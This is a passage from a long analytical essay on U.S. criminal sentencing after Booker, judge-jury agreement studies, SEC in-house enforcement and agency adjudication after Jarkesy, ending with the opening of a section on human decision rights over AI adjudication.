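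The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that prosecutors were inconsistent about whether to charge people with possessing child pornography, which carries no mandatory minimum, or with receiving it, which carries a five-year minimum. Most people who possess such images must have received them somehow, so the charge may depend more on the prosecutor than on the conduct.

Controlling for a judge's own decisions can also hide disparities in sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2023 regression controls for whether the judge went below the guideline range, so it compares defendants only with others who got the same decision. If judges grant that leniency less readily to Black defendants, the control removes part of the disparity the regression is meant to measure.

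Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi tried to avoid these problems by following cases from arrest to sentence, according to their summary in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013). This let them look for disparities in charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding as well as in sentences. To separate *Booker*'s effects from longer trends, they looked for an abrupt change in the racial gap at the time of the ruling. Judges, prosecutors and the kinds of crime coming to court would have changed little in a few weeks, so a sudden jump would point to *Booker* as the cause. They found no evidence that racial disparity had increased.

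Rehavi and Starr traced most of the otherwise unexplained sentencing gap between Black and white defendants to prosecutors' initial charges, especially charges with mandatory minimums. But even a study that begins with arrest misses disparities in who gets arrested. If the police look harder for drugs in Black neighbourhoods, the people they would have arrested elsewhere never enter the data.

A search for a sudden jump is also poorly suited to detecting a slow change. The Commission described the trends after *Booker* as gradual, and judges used their freedom much more after *Gall*. Starr and Rehavi's result is good evidence that *Booker* had no large immediate effect on the racial gap, but weaker evidence about the following decade.

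In a 2012 study, Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach covered more of that period, comparing times when the law gave judges more or less room to depart from the guidelines. In a review of research on judicial discretion, the Washington State Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes what appears to be their conclusion, that racial disparities were "generally lower during periods when judges had wider discretion". The disparities grew after the later Supreme Court decisions, but Fischman and Schanzenbach attributed this mainly to mandatory minimums.

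To illustrate their explanation, suppose judges start taking ten months off every sentence they are free to reduce. A defendant facing a mandatory minimum gets no reduction, since a judge normally cannot go below the statutory figure. If Black defendants face these minimums more often, the average gap between Black and white defendants widens, even if every judge treats defendants in the same position alike. On this account, judges' freedom helped widen the gap because mandatory minimums kept a larger share of Black defendants from getting the reductions.

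*Free at Last* (Yang 2015) found that the racial gap in sentences widened after *Booker*, and that it was larger among judges appointed after the ruling than among those who had worked under binding guidelines. That comparison is fairly persuasive because cases are randomly assigned, so both groups of judges in the same court should see similar defendants. Yang also found that prosecutors responded to the ruling by charging Black defendants with offenses that carried longer mandatory minimums. If she is right, both judges and prosecutors contributed to the wider gap, and controlling for the mandatory minimum would hide the prosecutors' part.

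These results conflict less than they seem to. Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden change, while Yang and the Commission compared longer periods. Fischman and Schanzenbach separated the effect of mandatory minimums from judges' other decisions. The gap probably widened somewhat in the years after *Booker*, but the Commission's 19.5 per cent is not a good estimate of how much judges' discretion contributed.

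A newer study, *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023), found that Black defendants' sentences averaged about 19 months longer than white defendants' before any adjustment. Demographic factors and elements of the guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months, leaving only about two unexplained nationally, although 14 districts still showed significant differences for minority defendants. Explaining the gap statistically does not justify it, because a defendant's criminal record and drug quantity, which help to explain his sentence, may both depend on where the police were looking and what the prosecutor chose to pursue.

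### Why these were not effects of using juries

The best-supported findings are that judges increasingly sentenced below the guideline range on their own initiative, and that a defendant's sentence came to depend more on which judge was assigned to the case. Both changes followed from giving judges more freedom. The *Booker* remedy left nearly all sentencing facts to judges, so federal juries had few new questions to decide.

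The timing supports this. The PROTECT Act pushed judges closer to the guidelines in 2003, and judges moved further from them after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. None of the three changed what a jury had to find.

Few defendants had a jury anyway. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted trials in 75 of 25,119 immigration cases and 186 of 5,080 fraud, theft and embezzlement cases in fiscal 2025.

If federal juries had taken over finding sentencing facts, sentences would probably have fallen mainly where prosecutors had weak evidence of drug weights or leadership roles. Differences between judges' sentences might even have narrowed, because the dissenters' proposal would have kept the guideline ranges binding.

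The Commission's main measure could not detect such a change, because it compares each sentence with the range that the judge's own findings produced. Freddie Booker's second sentence, again 30 years, was at the bottom of that range. A sentence like his counts in the statistics as following the guidelines, although it was more than eight years above the highest sentence the guidelines allowed on the jury's verdict alone.

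## How juries compare with judges and agency tribunals

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel compared juries with judges on the same evidence by asking judges who presided over jury trials what verdict they would have given themselves. Comparing jury trials with separate trials before a judge alone would not show whether juries and judges find different facts, because defendants who ask for a jury probably have different cases from those who don't. The sentencing figures after *Booker* cannot show this either, because they only compare judges with one another.

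Kalven and Zeisel surveyed 555 judges about 3,576 criminal trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the study with 318 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The judges in the 2005 study gave their own verdicts before hearing the jury's. The table counts each hung jury, one that could not agree, as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

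| Outcome | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of the 1950s trials and 75 per cent of the later ones. The rate barely changed, although juries had come to represent the public much better. When the two disagreed, the jury was more lenient about six times as often as the judge in the 1950s, and about three times as often in the later trials.

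The later study also found large local differences. Judge and jury agreed in nearly 90 per cent of trials in Los Angeles and Phoenix, but in only about 65 per cent in the Bronx and Washington. Washington judges would have convicted 25 defendants whom juries acquitted, and acquitted only 2 whom juries convicted. In Phoenix the juries were slightly harsher than the judges, though this is based on nine disagreements. Lawyers decide which cases to take to trial partly by guessing what local juries will do, so some of these differences may come from the cases rather than from the judges and juries.

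### Why juries acquit more often

Eisenberg and colleagues found little support for the common suspicion that jurors don't follow complicated evidence. Judge and jury agreed in 76 per cent of the trials where the judge thought the evidence simple and 81 per cent of those where the judge thought it moderately complex. They agreed in only 7 of the 13 trials where the judge thought it very complex, but 13 trials are too few to support a conclusion. These results slightly ease Justice Breyer's worry that jurors could not cope with detailed sentencing facts, though probably few of the trials resembled a securities fraud case.

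The better explanation is that juries require slightly stronger proof than judges do. The judges rated the evidence against each defendant from 1 to 7. At the midpoint of 4, they would have convicted 65 per cent of defendants, while juries convicted about half. At 5, judges would have convicted more than 90 per cent and juries convicted nearly 80. The gap in cases with middling evidence also appeared when the researchers used jurors' ratings instead. Both groups were plainly responding to the strength of the evidence.

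Kalven and Zeisel also thought that close evidence "liberated" jurors to act on their sympathies or their dislike of a law, as Farrell and Givelber explain in *Liberation Reconsidered* (2010). A cautious jury and a sympathetic one would both acquit in a close case, so verdicts alone cannot distinguish caution from sympathy. A newer but preliminary analysis, PoliSciData's *Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently?*, suggests that judges are more severe than even individual jurors free of group influence. If that holds up, deliberation cannot explain the whole gap in severity between judges and juries.

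These findings fit the *Apprendi* cases imperfectly, because the *Apprendi* rule changed both who finds a fact and how sure the fact-finder must be. In the agreement studies, judge and jury both applied the reasonable doubt standard, but a judge at sentencing needs only a preponderance of the evidence. In an older survey cited by Eisenberg and colleagues, 106 judges expressed the two standards as probabilities, averaging 89 per cent for reasonable doubt and 61 per cent for preponderance. A defendant could therefore gain a good deal from the *Apprendi* rule even if juries and judges thought exactly alike.

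The 25 jurors in the same survey gave almost the same figure for both standards, 79 per cent for criminal cases and 77 per cent for civil ones. The sample is tiny, and trial juries have been stricter with prosecutors than these figures imply. But if jurors do require about 77 per cent certainty in a civil case, an agency would win less often before a jury than it should under the preponderance standard.

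### Why agreement is not accuracy

Nobody knows the right verdict in most of these trials. If a witness lies convincingly and both judge and jury would convict an innocent man, the study counts the case as agreement, even though both are wrong.

When most trials end in conviction, two decision-makers will also agree fairly often by chance. Kalven and Zeisel's judges would have convicted 83 per cent of defendants, and the juries convicted 67 per cent. If each had chosen whom to convict at random, at those rates, they would have agreed about 61 per cent of the time. The actual agreement rate of 78 per cent is clearly higher, but only by about 17 percentage points.

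Disagreements between judges and juries are more informative than agreements. If every case has one right verdict, either the judge or the jury was wrong whenever they differed, which happened in 22 of every 100 trials. The average of their two error rates was therefore at least 11 per 100 trials, and higher if they were ever both wrong. The figures don't show which made more errors. Juries may have acquitted guilty people, or judges may have been too willing to convict on weak evidence.

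The judges' verdicts also had no consequences, which may have made the judges less careful. Judges sometimes knew facts that the jury never heard, though Kalven and Zeisel thought this explained few disagreements. The studies covered only jury trials. Defendants who expect more sympathy from a judge can often choose a bench trial, and juries might not be more lenient than judges in those cases.

The Supreme Court still relied on Kalven and Zeisel in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), which applied the Sixth Amendment jury right to the states. According to *Liberation Reconsidered*, the Court cited them against the charge that juries are "little better than a roll of dice". The rate at which judges and juries agreed shows that verdicts aren't random. The Court also relied on the book for the claim that juries reach sound conclusions, which the agreement rate doesn't establish.

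### The SEC's record at home and in court

Critics of the SEC compared how often it won before its own administrative law judges and in federal court, because no one seems to have asked federal judges to record how they would have decided the agency's in-house cases. In May 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that over about five years the SEC had won 90 per cent of contested cases before its administrative law judges and 69 per cent in federal court. In an update that ran to September 2015, the figures were 86 and 70 per cent, according to the bankruptcy organisation ABI.

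*Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (Velikonja, 2017) traces the wide influence of the newspaper's reporting. Judge Jed Rakoff quoted the newspaper's earlier figures in a speech criticising the SEC. Supporters of a bill to let defendants move their cases to court relied on the reporting, as did half of the public comments on the SEC's proposed changes to its hearing rules.

Some of the samples were very small. The paper's first story, in October 2014, compared six wins out of six in the SEC's hearings with 11 out of 18 in court. Court results also varied widely over time. By Velikonja's count, the SEC lost against 9 of 14 defendants at trial between October 2013 and January 2014, then against only 3 of 35 over the next two years. A reporter could therefore have put its success rate at trial at 36 per cent or 91 per cent, depending on the period chosen.

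Even with more cases, a raw win rate can mislead, because the SEC chose where to bring each one. If it won 95 per cent of simple cases and 60 per cent of insider trading cases wherever it brought them, but sent most of the simple ones to its own judges, its overall win rate could be higher before those judges even though the choice of forum didn't affect its chances in either kind of case.

| Type of case | In-house cases | In-house wins | Court cases | Court wins |
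|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80 | 76 | 20 | 19 |
| Insider trading | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| All | 100 | 88 | 100 | 67 |

The SEC's win rate appears to be 21 percentage points higher in-house than in court, the same gap the newspaper reported in May 2015, even though the forum makes no difference by assumption. Defaults can widen the gap. If another 100 people never answer the SEC's in-house charges and lose automatically, its in-house win rate rises to 94 per cent, although no judge has weighed any more evidence.

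Settlements can have the opposite effect and hide a real advantage. Suppose the SEC charges 40 defendants in court, 30 with a 30 per cent chance of winning and 10 with a 50 per cent chance. If all of them fight, the SEC wins 65 per cent of the cases on average. If it instead charges them in a tribunal where everyone's chance is 15 points lower, the 30 weaker defendants settle and the other 10 fight with a 35 per cent chance each. The SEC again wins 65 per cent of contested cases, even though 30 people have settled because of where it charged them.

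### What happens after adjustment

Velikonja collected the SEC's enforcement actions against 10,967 defendants from fiscal 2007 to 2015. Most defendants settled or defaulted, so the win rates come from a much smaller group. The SEC won 90 per cent of the cases that administrative law judges decided and 88 per cent of those that federal judges decided.

The gap the newspaper reported had two main sources. One was the mix of cases, much as in the example above. The SEC found insider trading and accounting fraud harder to prove in either forum, and usually took those cases to court. The other was how the newspaper counted summary judgments, in which a federal judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in real dispute. According to Velikonja's later post *What is Lucia About?*, the newspaper left these rulings out of the court figures but counted the equivalent rulings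 by the SEC's own judges.

That omission matters because 420 of the 604 cases that judges decided ended in summary judgment, and the SEC won 96 per cent of those. If the 88 per cent court win rate covers the same 604 cases, the SEC must have won about 70 per cent of the rest, which is almost exactly the newspaper's figure for federal court.

Velikonja also ran 33 regressions to test whether the forum predicted the result. The forum was a significant predictor at the 5 per cent level in 3 of them, when one or two would be likely by chance. *Amicus Brief of David Zaring* (2018) likewise argued to the Supreme Court that defendants did no better before judges than before the SEC's tribunal. The SEC's inspector general investigated a retired administrative law judge's allegations of bias and reported in January 2016 that he had found no evidence to support them, according to the law firm Burr.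 His finding carries less weight than the statistics because an inspector general works inside the agency.

Given all this, the Wall Street Journal's figures don't seem to be evidence of bias. But the forum hasn't been shown to be neutral either, as Velikonja acknowledges, because researchers cannot observe how strong the evidence was in each case. If the SEC brought its weaker cases in its own tribunal and still won about as often as in court, the forum was probably helping it.

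*The SEC's Shift to Administrative Proceedings* (Choi and Pritchard 2017) gives some reason to suspect this. It covers actions against public companies outside the financial sector, which the SEC could not fine in its own hearings until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. New court actions fell from 27 in 2010 to 4 in 2015, while in-house actions rose from 9 to 16. The in-house cases brought after the act tended to be weaker than those before it and less likely to attract press attention. They also involved larger sums and longer periods of wrongdoing, which Choi and Pritchard treat as signs of complexity. Companies became more willing to cooperate with the agency.

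This is what we would expect if the SEC believed it had an advantage in its own tribunal, but that advantage need not have been a better chance of winning. In-house cases were also quicker and cheaper, which would make weaker cases worth bringing even if the tribunal were perfectly fair. Average penalties rose in court as well, so something besides the forum was pushing them up. Most of these companies also settled on the day the SEC filed its case, so the outcomes reflect bargaining more than fact-finding.

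The procedures could also have hurt defendants even if the judge was unbiased. Hearings typically began about four months after the SEC filed charges, by which time its staff had often spent more than a year investigating. Defendants generally could not question witnesses under oath before the hearing, as they could in court. The SEC relaxed both rules in 2016, too late to affect the cases in these studies. *Fair or Foul* (Grundfest, 2016) points out that appealing was also risky, because the commissioners reconsidered the case from the beginning and could increase the penalty.

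Federal judges decided 420 cases, about 70 per cent of those decided, by summary judgment, without a jury hearing the evidence. This is awkward for the jury right that *Jarkesy* later recognised, and it means the comparison is mostly between two kinds of professional judge. Rajat Gupta's insider trading case shows how little a move to court could change. The SEC charged him in-house after suing 27 other people from the same investigation in court, and he objected to being singled out. The SEC dropped the case and sued him in court, where it won by summary judgment in 2013. By then, a jury had convicted him in a separate criminal case.

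### Popular control and getting the facts right

Justice Scalia's defence of the jury in his opinion for the Supreme Court in *Blakely* doesn't depend on any of these results. He called the jury a "circuitbreaker in the State's machinery of justice" and wrote that jurors are meant to control the courts as voters control the legislature and the executive. He quoted Thomas Jefferson, who thought that if the people had to be left out of either the legislature or the judiciary, it should be the legislature.

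From that point of view, the 19 per cent of trials in which the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted may be the system working properly. Who the jurors are also matters. In the Bronx, 72 per cent of judges were white, but only 14 per cent of jurors were in the trials Eisenberg and colleagues studied. Someone who wants the public to control punishment could reasonably prefer those juries without knowing whether they were more accurate than judges.

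Breyer cared more about whether the punishment fitted what the offender had really done. He wrote in his *Blakely* dissent that judges, probation officers and parole boards had looked for the truth about offenders for over a century, partly through informal inquiry. He feared that jury trials would hinder that search. Scalia replied that Breyer's faith in professionals was an argument against juries generally. That is a little unfair, since Breyer wanted juries to keep deciding guilt, but he did need a reason to trust them with guilt and not with sentencing facts. His reasons were mainly the practical ones he repeated in *Booker*.

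The comparison with voting also works better for some facts than for others. Voters who choose lower taxes haven't made a factual mistake, but a jury asked whether Freddie Booker had another 566 grams of crack can get it wrong, and he could spend years in prison as a result. Popular control seems a poor reason to accept a less accurate answer to that question. It is a much better reason to let a jury decide whether Ralph Blakely was deliberately cruel, because that depends partly on what his neighbours consider cruel.

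## What agencies did after Jarkesy

In the months before the Supreme Court decided *Jarkesy* in June 2024, the SEC's administrative law judges had a total of two cases and had received no new ones since at least October 2023, according to the SEC's *Report on Administrative Proceedings* (2025). The ruling took away the SEC's power to fine people for fraud in-house, but the agency had already almost stopped using that power in contested cases, so much of the ruling's apparent effect predates it.

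### The retreat before the ruling

The SEC's use of its own tribunal peaked in fiscal 2015, the year ending September 30, 2015. Carlton Fields' *The SEC's Administrative Law Courts Are At A Crossroads* counts 645 in-house filings that year and 162 in federal court. *Beyond Jarkesy* (Uyeda and Marinaro, 2025) reports that the share of insider trading cases the SEC brought in-house rose from 2 per cent in fiscal 2013 to 35 per cent in the first half of fiscal 2015.

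Those totals include settled cases, and the SEC had already begun bringing more of its contested cases in federal court. In the three months to September 2015, it sent only 4 of its 36 contested cases to its own judges. Defendants were by then suing over the fairness of the SEC's hearings, and Carlton Fields attributes the shift to that pressure.

One of these challenges succeeded in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018). The Supreme Court held that the SEC's judges were "Officers of the United States", whom only the President, a court or the head of an agency may appoint. Nobody with that power had properly appointed the judge in Lucia's case, so Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before someone else. The defect was easy to fix. The SEC had already ratified its judges' appointments in November 2017 and could have gone on using them much as before.

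Instead, the SEC began to send most contested in-house cases to its five commissioners. Uyeda, a commissioner since 2022 and acting chairman in 2025, sees little practical difference, because the commissioners don't sit together to hear witnesses. Staff lawyers review the record and draft an opinion for them, and those lawyers, like the enforcement staff, answer to the chairman. The same commissioners who authorised a case may then decide it. Despite complaints about the job, an administrative law judge at least reached a first decision without the chairman's approval. By fiscal 2023 the judges' office had seven full-time staff.

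So defendants in these cases had decision-makers who were less independent of the prosecuting agency after *Lucia* than before it, even though the challenge to the tribunal had succeeded. This also means that most of the fall in the judges' caseload was not due to *Jarkesy*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Political Review of Agency Adjudication and Recommendations for Reform* (2024) found that the number of decisions by the judges had fallen every year, especially since 2020, while the commissioners' share rose.

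The table combines data from that SEC report and the SEC's *Report on Administrative Proceedings* (2026). It covers new cases sent for a hearing and excludes those that settled at the outset.

| Six months beginning | New cases before in-house judges | New cases before the commissioners | Commissioners' cases pending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0 | 25 | 153 |
| April 2024 | 0 | 47 | 146 |
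| October 2024 | 4 | 61 | 124 |
| April 2025 | 0 | 25 | 89 |
| October 2025 | 2 | 7 | 84 |

The Court decided *Jarkesy* near the middle of the second period. The SEC opened more in-house cases in the next six months, and the steep fall came later. The increase is less surprising given that most of the commissioners' cases, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, are about whether to revoke the registration of a company's securities. *Jarkesy* concerned fines for fraud, and revocation is not a fine.

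### The accountants' cases

The ruling's clearest effect was on the SEC's malpractice cases against accountants, which the ruling did not mention. Rule 102(e) lets the SEC suspend or ban accountants and lawyers from practising before it for unprofessional conduct. Gillison (2024), in *US SEC abandons in-house malpractice suits after Supreme Court ruling*, reported that between August 2 and 19, 2024, the agency's enforcement lawyers moved to dismiss all eight of their active malpractice cases against accountants. Some dated back to 2021, and the SEC was close to winning some of them.

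The SEC gave no explanation, but the timing suggests it was responding to a lawsuit by Edward Hackert, a New York accountant accused of failing to supervise more than 200 audits. Hackert, who denied the accusation, had sued the SEC in February, arguing that its proceeding was unconstitutional. A 2023 Supreme Court decision, *Axon v. FTC*, had made such suits easier by letting people challenge an agency's tribunal in court before the tribunal had finished their cases. On July 25 Hackert updated his suit to cite *Jarkesy*. The first motion to dismiss one of the eight cases came eight days later, and the motion in his own case came six days after that.

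By dropping its in-house proceedings against accountants, the SEC avoided the risk that a loss in Hackert would set a precedent against it in malpractice cases generally. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Dismisses In-House Proceedings Against Accountants Following Jarkesy* (2024) compares a dismissed case that included a claim for civil penalties, which *Jarkesy* plainly put in doubt, with another that sought only remedial orders, which *Jarkesy* did not obviously affect.

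These cases didn't move to court, because the usual view is that the SEC can bring malpractice cases only in-house. A former SEC trial lawyer told Gillison that there might be ways to sue in federal court, but nobody had tested them. Because of the ruling, these eight accountants got no hearing of any kind. One of them, Ira Viener of New Jersey, said he had done nothing wrong but could not afford to defend himself. He avoided a penalty he might not have deserved, but never got a decision clearing him.

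Gillison places all eight cases before the SEC's judges that summer, but the SEC's own count shows only two there. Most of the eight were probably waiting for the commissioners instead, since the SEC had been sending its contested cases to them.

The eight are easy to confuse with the more than 40 in-house cases the SEC dropped in 2023. It dropped those because of a technical mishap, unrelated to juries, that officials said threatened the integrity of the process.

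### Bans and settlements

The SEC still uses in-house proceedings to ban people from the securities industry. In a typical "follow-on" case, after a criminal court has convicted someone or a civil court has ordered him to stop breaking the law, the SEC decides whether to bar him from working as a broker or adviser. A federal district court in Washington, DC, held that *Jarkesy* did not prevent this, according to Regulatory Oversight's *DC Federal District Court Confirms Jarkesy Does Not Bar SEC From Seeking* (2026). The defendants, the Sztroms, have appealed. The court left constitutional objections to the appeals courts, which can hear them once the SEC has issued a final order, so its decision supports the SEC less than the result suggests.

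Lemelson, a hedge fund adviser facing another follow-on case, sued to stop the SEC from bringing it before the agency's own judges, arguing in part that the President could not control or remove them. The law lets the SEC dismiss a judge only for good cause, which a separate board must confirm, and the President can't freely dismiss that board's members either. The Justice Department defended this arrangement under the first Trump administration and under Biden, but on February 18, 2025, it told the court that it would no longer do so.

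This objection is in tension with the one in *Jarkesy*, where Justice Gorsuch complained that the SEC's judges were too close to the agency bringing the case. If the Justice Department succeeds, the judges will be easier for their superiors to fire, and presumably less willing to rule against them. Both objections make the tribunal harder to use, but only the one in *Jarkesy* would leave a defendant with a more independent judge.

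The SEC's judges received only two new cases between October 2025 and March 2026, and decided one of them after 82 days. The law firm Carlton Fields had doubted that the SEC would file any new contested cases in a forum that the Justice Department had in effect called unconstitutional.

The SEC can still settle cases through in-house orders because a company that agrees to pay gives up its right to a jury, and the agency continued to do so after *Jarkesy*. From fiscal 2022 to early fiscal 2025, settled in-house orders imposed $2.3 billion in penalties on firms that did not keep employees' text messages about business, according to an SEC (2026) statistical release. No judge or jury decided the facts in those cases, and *Jarkesy* did not require a judge or jury to do so.

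It might not have required one even if the firms had fought. Rules about which records to keep look more like the trench regulations in *Atlas Roofing* than like fraud. Uyeda and Marinaro think that is a poor reason to deny anyone a court. They calculate that a firm that failed to keep 9,500 messages could face a penalty of $1.1 billion or more if each lost message counts as a separate violation. They would choose between the SEC's tribunal and a court based on what the agency is asking for, regardless of whether the rule resembles an old common-law claim. That would be easier to apply than the Supreme Court's test and, unlike that test, would take into account the size of the threatened penalty.

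### Why the SEC brought fewer cases

The SEC has brought far fewer enforcement actions in total since the ruling. It brought between 583 and 862 a year from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2024 (Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson, *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory*, 2026), but 348 in fiscal 2026, the fewest since 1991 (The Straits Times, *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration*, 2026). The figures below come from Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) and, for fiscal 2022, Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Standalone actions are new cases that don't depend on an earlier judgment, and the SEC brings them both in court and in-house.

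| Fiscal year | Standalone | Follow-on | Late or missing company reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 | 169 | 129 | 760 |
| 2023 | 501 | 162 | 121 | 784 |
| 2024 | 431 | 93 | 59 | 583 |
| 2025 | 303 | 69 | 84 | 456 |
| 2026 | 235 | 47 | 66 | 348 |

The decline in this table doesn't match the timing of *Jarkesy*. The total fell by 201 in fiscal 2024, but the ruling applied to only the last three months of that year. Nearly two-thirds of the fall came from follow-on cases and cases about missing reports, neither of which typically involves the fraud penalties at issue in the ruling.

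Fiscal 2025 gives a better test, because it began three months after *Jarkesy* and included a change of president. The SEC was unusually busy in the autumn of 2024, when it should have been quiet if the ruling had crippled it. About half of the year's 456 actions came before Donald Trump's inauguration on January 20. (Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026) puts it at nearly half, and Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* at more than half.) That is around 60 a month, compared with 49 a month in fiscal 2024 and under 30 a month for the rest of fiscal 2025.

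Actions against public companies and their subsidiaries fell even more sharply. Researchers at New York University and Cornerstone Research counted 56 in fiscal 2025, according to Mint's *SEC enforcement actions plummet during Trump administration, research finds* (2025). Gary Gensler's SEC started 52 of them before he left on inauguration day. The agency brought three in the second half of the fiscal year, the fewest in any half-year in the researchers' database. The previous low was 19, also after a change of administration, in 2017.

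Some of the decline is the ordinary lull while a new chairman chooses his staff, and some of the early surge was probably Gensler's staff hurrying to file before they lost control. The new leadership complained of "an unprecedented rush". But the numbers kept falling in fiscal 2026, when the lull should have ended. Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, wants the agency to concentrate on ordinary fraud, and in its fiscal 2025 results the agency accused earlier leaders of bringing cases to "run up numbers" (SEC, 2026). Many enforcement staff also left. These factors are enough to explain most of the decline without Jarkesy.

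The mix of cases also suggests that the loss of in-house penalties was not the main cause of the decline in SEC actions. *Jarkesy* should have made standalone fraud cases harder to bring and had little effect on follow-on bans. Between fiscal 2023 and 2026, however, standalone actions fell by 53 per cent and follow-on cases by 71 per cent. The comparison is rough, because follow-on cases depend on earlier judgments and will fall if the SEC wins fewer of those. Lawsuits like the Sztroms' may also have made the agency cautious about bans.

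*Jarkesy* may have mattered more for cases that were barely worth bringing. A contested case takes more of an agency's time in federal court than in its own tribunal, which would be a bigger problem for an agency that has lost many of its lawyers. The law firm Carlton Fields expected the SEC to bring fewer complex accounting cases and to drop some minor ones. The annual totals can't separate this effect from a chairman's decision to bring fewer cases, since both would reduce the number of standalone actions.

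They also do not show whether juries heard more cases. Astarita, in *SEC Enforcement FY 2025*, reports that the agency won "several trials" and summary judgments that year, but does not say how many of the trials had juries. In the years before *Jarkesy*, federal judges decided most of the SEC's contested cases by summary judgment, so even a large shift of cases into court might produce few jury verdicts.

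### Other agencies

Early readings of *Jarkesy* differed widely on how many agencies it covered. The GW Regulatory Studies Center presumed in September 2024 that no federal agency could still impose penalties through its own hearings. The law firm Proskauer thought the ruling might send many agencies' penalty cases to court but probably did not affect their other orders. According to CEI, a free-market advocacy group, people have since sued several agencies over their tribunals, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks, and the Federal Aviation Administration.

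Two 2025 decisions by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, show that an agency's power to impose penalties in-house depends heavily on the type of rule it is enforcing. In *Axalta Coating Systems v. FAA*, the court upheld a $1,900 fine that the aviation agency had imposed in-house over a shipment of paint that leaked. It reasoned that the rules on packing hazardous materials, like the trench rules in *Atlas Roofing*, had no real common-law counterpart. In *Sun Valley Orchards v. Department of Labor*, the department had ordered a New Jersey farm to pay more than half a million dollars in penalties and back wages over its treatment of foreign workers on temporary farm visas. The department argued that the case involved public rights because it was an immigration matter. The court held that the case belonged in a federal court because the dispute was about whether the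 farm had kept its promises to its workers, which resembled a contract claim.

The second decision threatens agencies more, because many regulatory duties resemble duties under contract or negligence law if a judge describes them generally enough. The size of the penalty gives a defendant good reason to argue for such a description.

President Trump's administration has used *Jarkesy* more broadly than the Court did. In April 2025 he signed a memorandum telling agencies to find and repeal regulations that were unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Jarkesy*. That is a slightly strange use of the case, because the Court said where the SEC must prove fraud and left the ban on fraud untouched. An agency that loses its tribunal has reason to rewrite its hearing rules, but that alone is no reason to repeal the duties the hearings enforced.

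### Refusing to pay after the FCC ruling

The FCC ruling of June 2026 gave agencies a way to keep issuing penalty orders, as long as nobody has to pay before a jury trial is available. According to the Congressional Research Service, a brief in the case identified at least eleven other federal statutes with similar procedures. The Department of Energy, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Department of Health and Human Services all use a version of this procedure.

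The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydroelectric dams. If it thinks a dam's operator has broken the rules, it may hold an informal hearing and issue a penalty order. If the operator hasn't paid after 60 days, FERC can sue in a district court, which must "review de novo the law and the facts involved". Companies have challenged this procedure, and the court paused their case to wait for other rulings, including the one in the FCC case. FERC's procedure seems likely to survive if the statute allows a jury to find the facts. But the companies can still argue that it doesn't, because it provides for a review, whereas the FCC's statute provides for a trial.

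These procedures work only if companies usually pay or the government usually sues, and the ruling has made companies less likely to pay because they now know they owe nothing before a trial. The company in the earlier example would do better to pay a $500,000 penalty than to face a trial costing it $550,000 on average. But if the government sues over only one unpaid order in four, refusing costs the company about $137,500 on average. With these penalty and trial costs, it should refuse unless it thinks the chance of being sued is above about 90 per cent. It may still pay to protect its reputation or to stay on good terms with its regulator, but it is under much less legal pressure to do so.

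How often the government sues will depend largely on the Justice Department, because the FCC and many other agencies can't bring these suits themselves. The department has its own priorities and limited staff, and it may decline to sue after reviewing an agency's evidence. This is a bigger change for an agency like the FCC than *Jarkesy* was for the SEC, which could always send its own lawyers to court. The Congressional Research Service also reports the view that the extra work for the department may be fairly small.

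According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), the Supreme Court took "no view" on whether a company must pay an FCC penalty before asking an appeals court to review it. The carriers had assumed that it must. If they were wrong, that could affect these choices, because a company that mainly disputes the FCC's reading of the law could get a court ruling without paying.

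People who expect enforcement to weaken can point to the incentive to refuse payment and to the eight accountants whose cases ended. Others expect the same cases to move to court, and the Third Circuit's decision on the paint shipment suggests that many needn't move. Enforcement seems likely to weaken where an agency can't take its cases to court or depends on another department to sue for it. For other agencies, it is too early to tell. The FCC ruling was less than four months old when fiscal 2026 ended, and the Justice Department has five years to sue over an FCC order, so an unpaid order from summer 2026 may still lead to a trial in 2031.

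Congress could settle some of this by copying the FCC's procedure into other statutes, or by letting more agencies bring their own suits so that they don't depend on the Justice Department. After *Jarkesy*, some members introduced bills that would instead let a person facing an agency hearing move the case to federal court. Anyone who chose to stay for the agency's quicker and cheaper hearing would, in effect, waive a jury. The FCC ruling gives that idea some support, since the Court accepted a similar choice there. A removal law would be more generous to defendants in one respect, because under it AT&T could have demanded a trial at the start, whether or not the government ever decided to sue.

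## Human decision rights over AI adjudication

A human decision right legally entitles someone to have a person, not an automated system, make or remake a decision about their case. People who expect AI systems to decide more cases want this choice between a machine and a human, much like the choice of forum in the bills that followed *Jarkesy*.

Huq (2020), a law professor, connected this demand to the jury cases in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Defendants had used the Sixth Amendment mainly against judges who found facts. Huq reasoned that if the amendment stops a judge from taking a jury's place, it should also stop a machine from doing so. That seems right, but the argument applies only to facts that a jury must find. Governments and companies mostly automate other decisions, such as who gets a benefit or a loan.

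The proposed rights differ in when a human becomes involved and whether anyone has to ask:

- The law can keep machines out of a kind of decision altogether.
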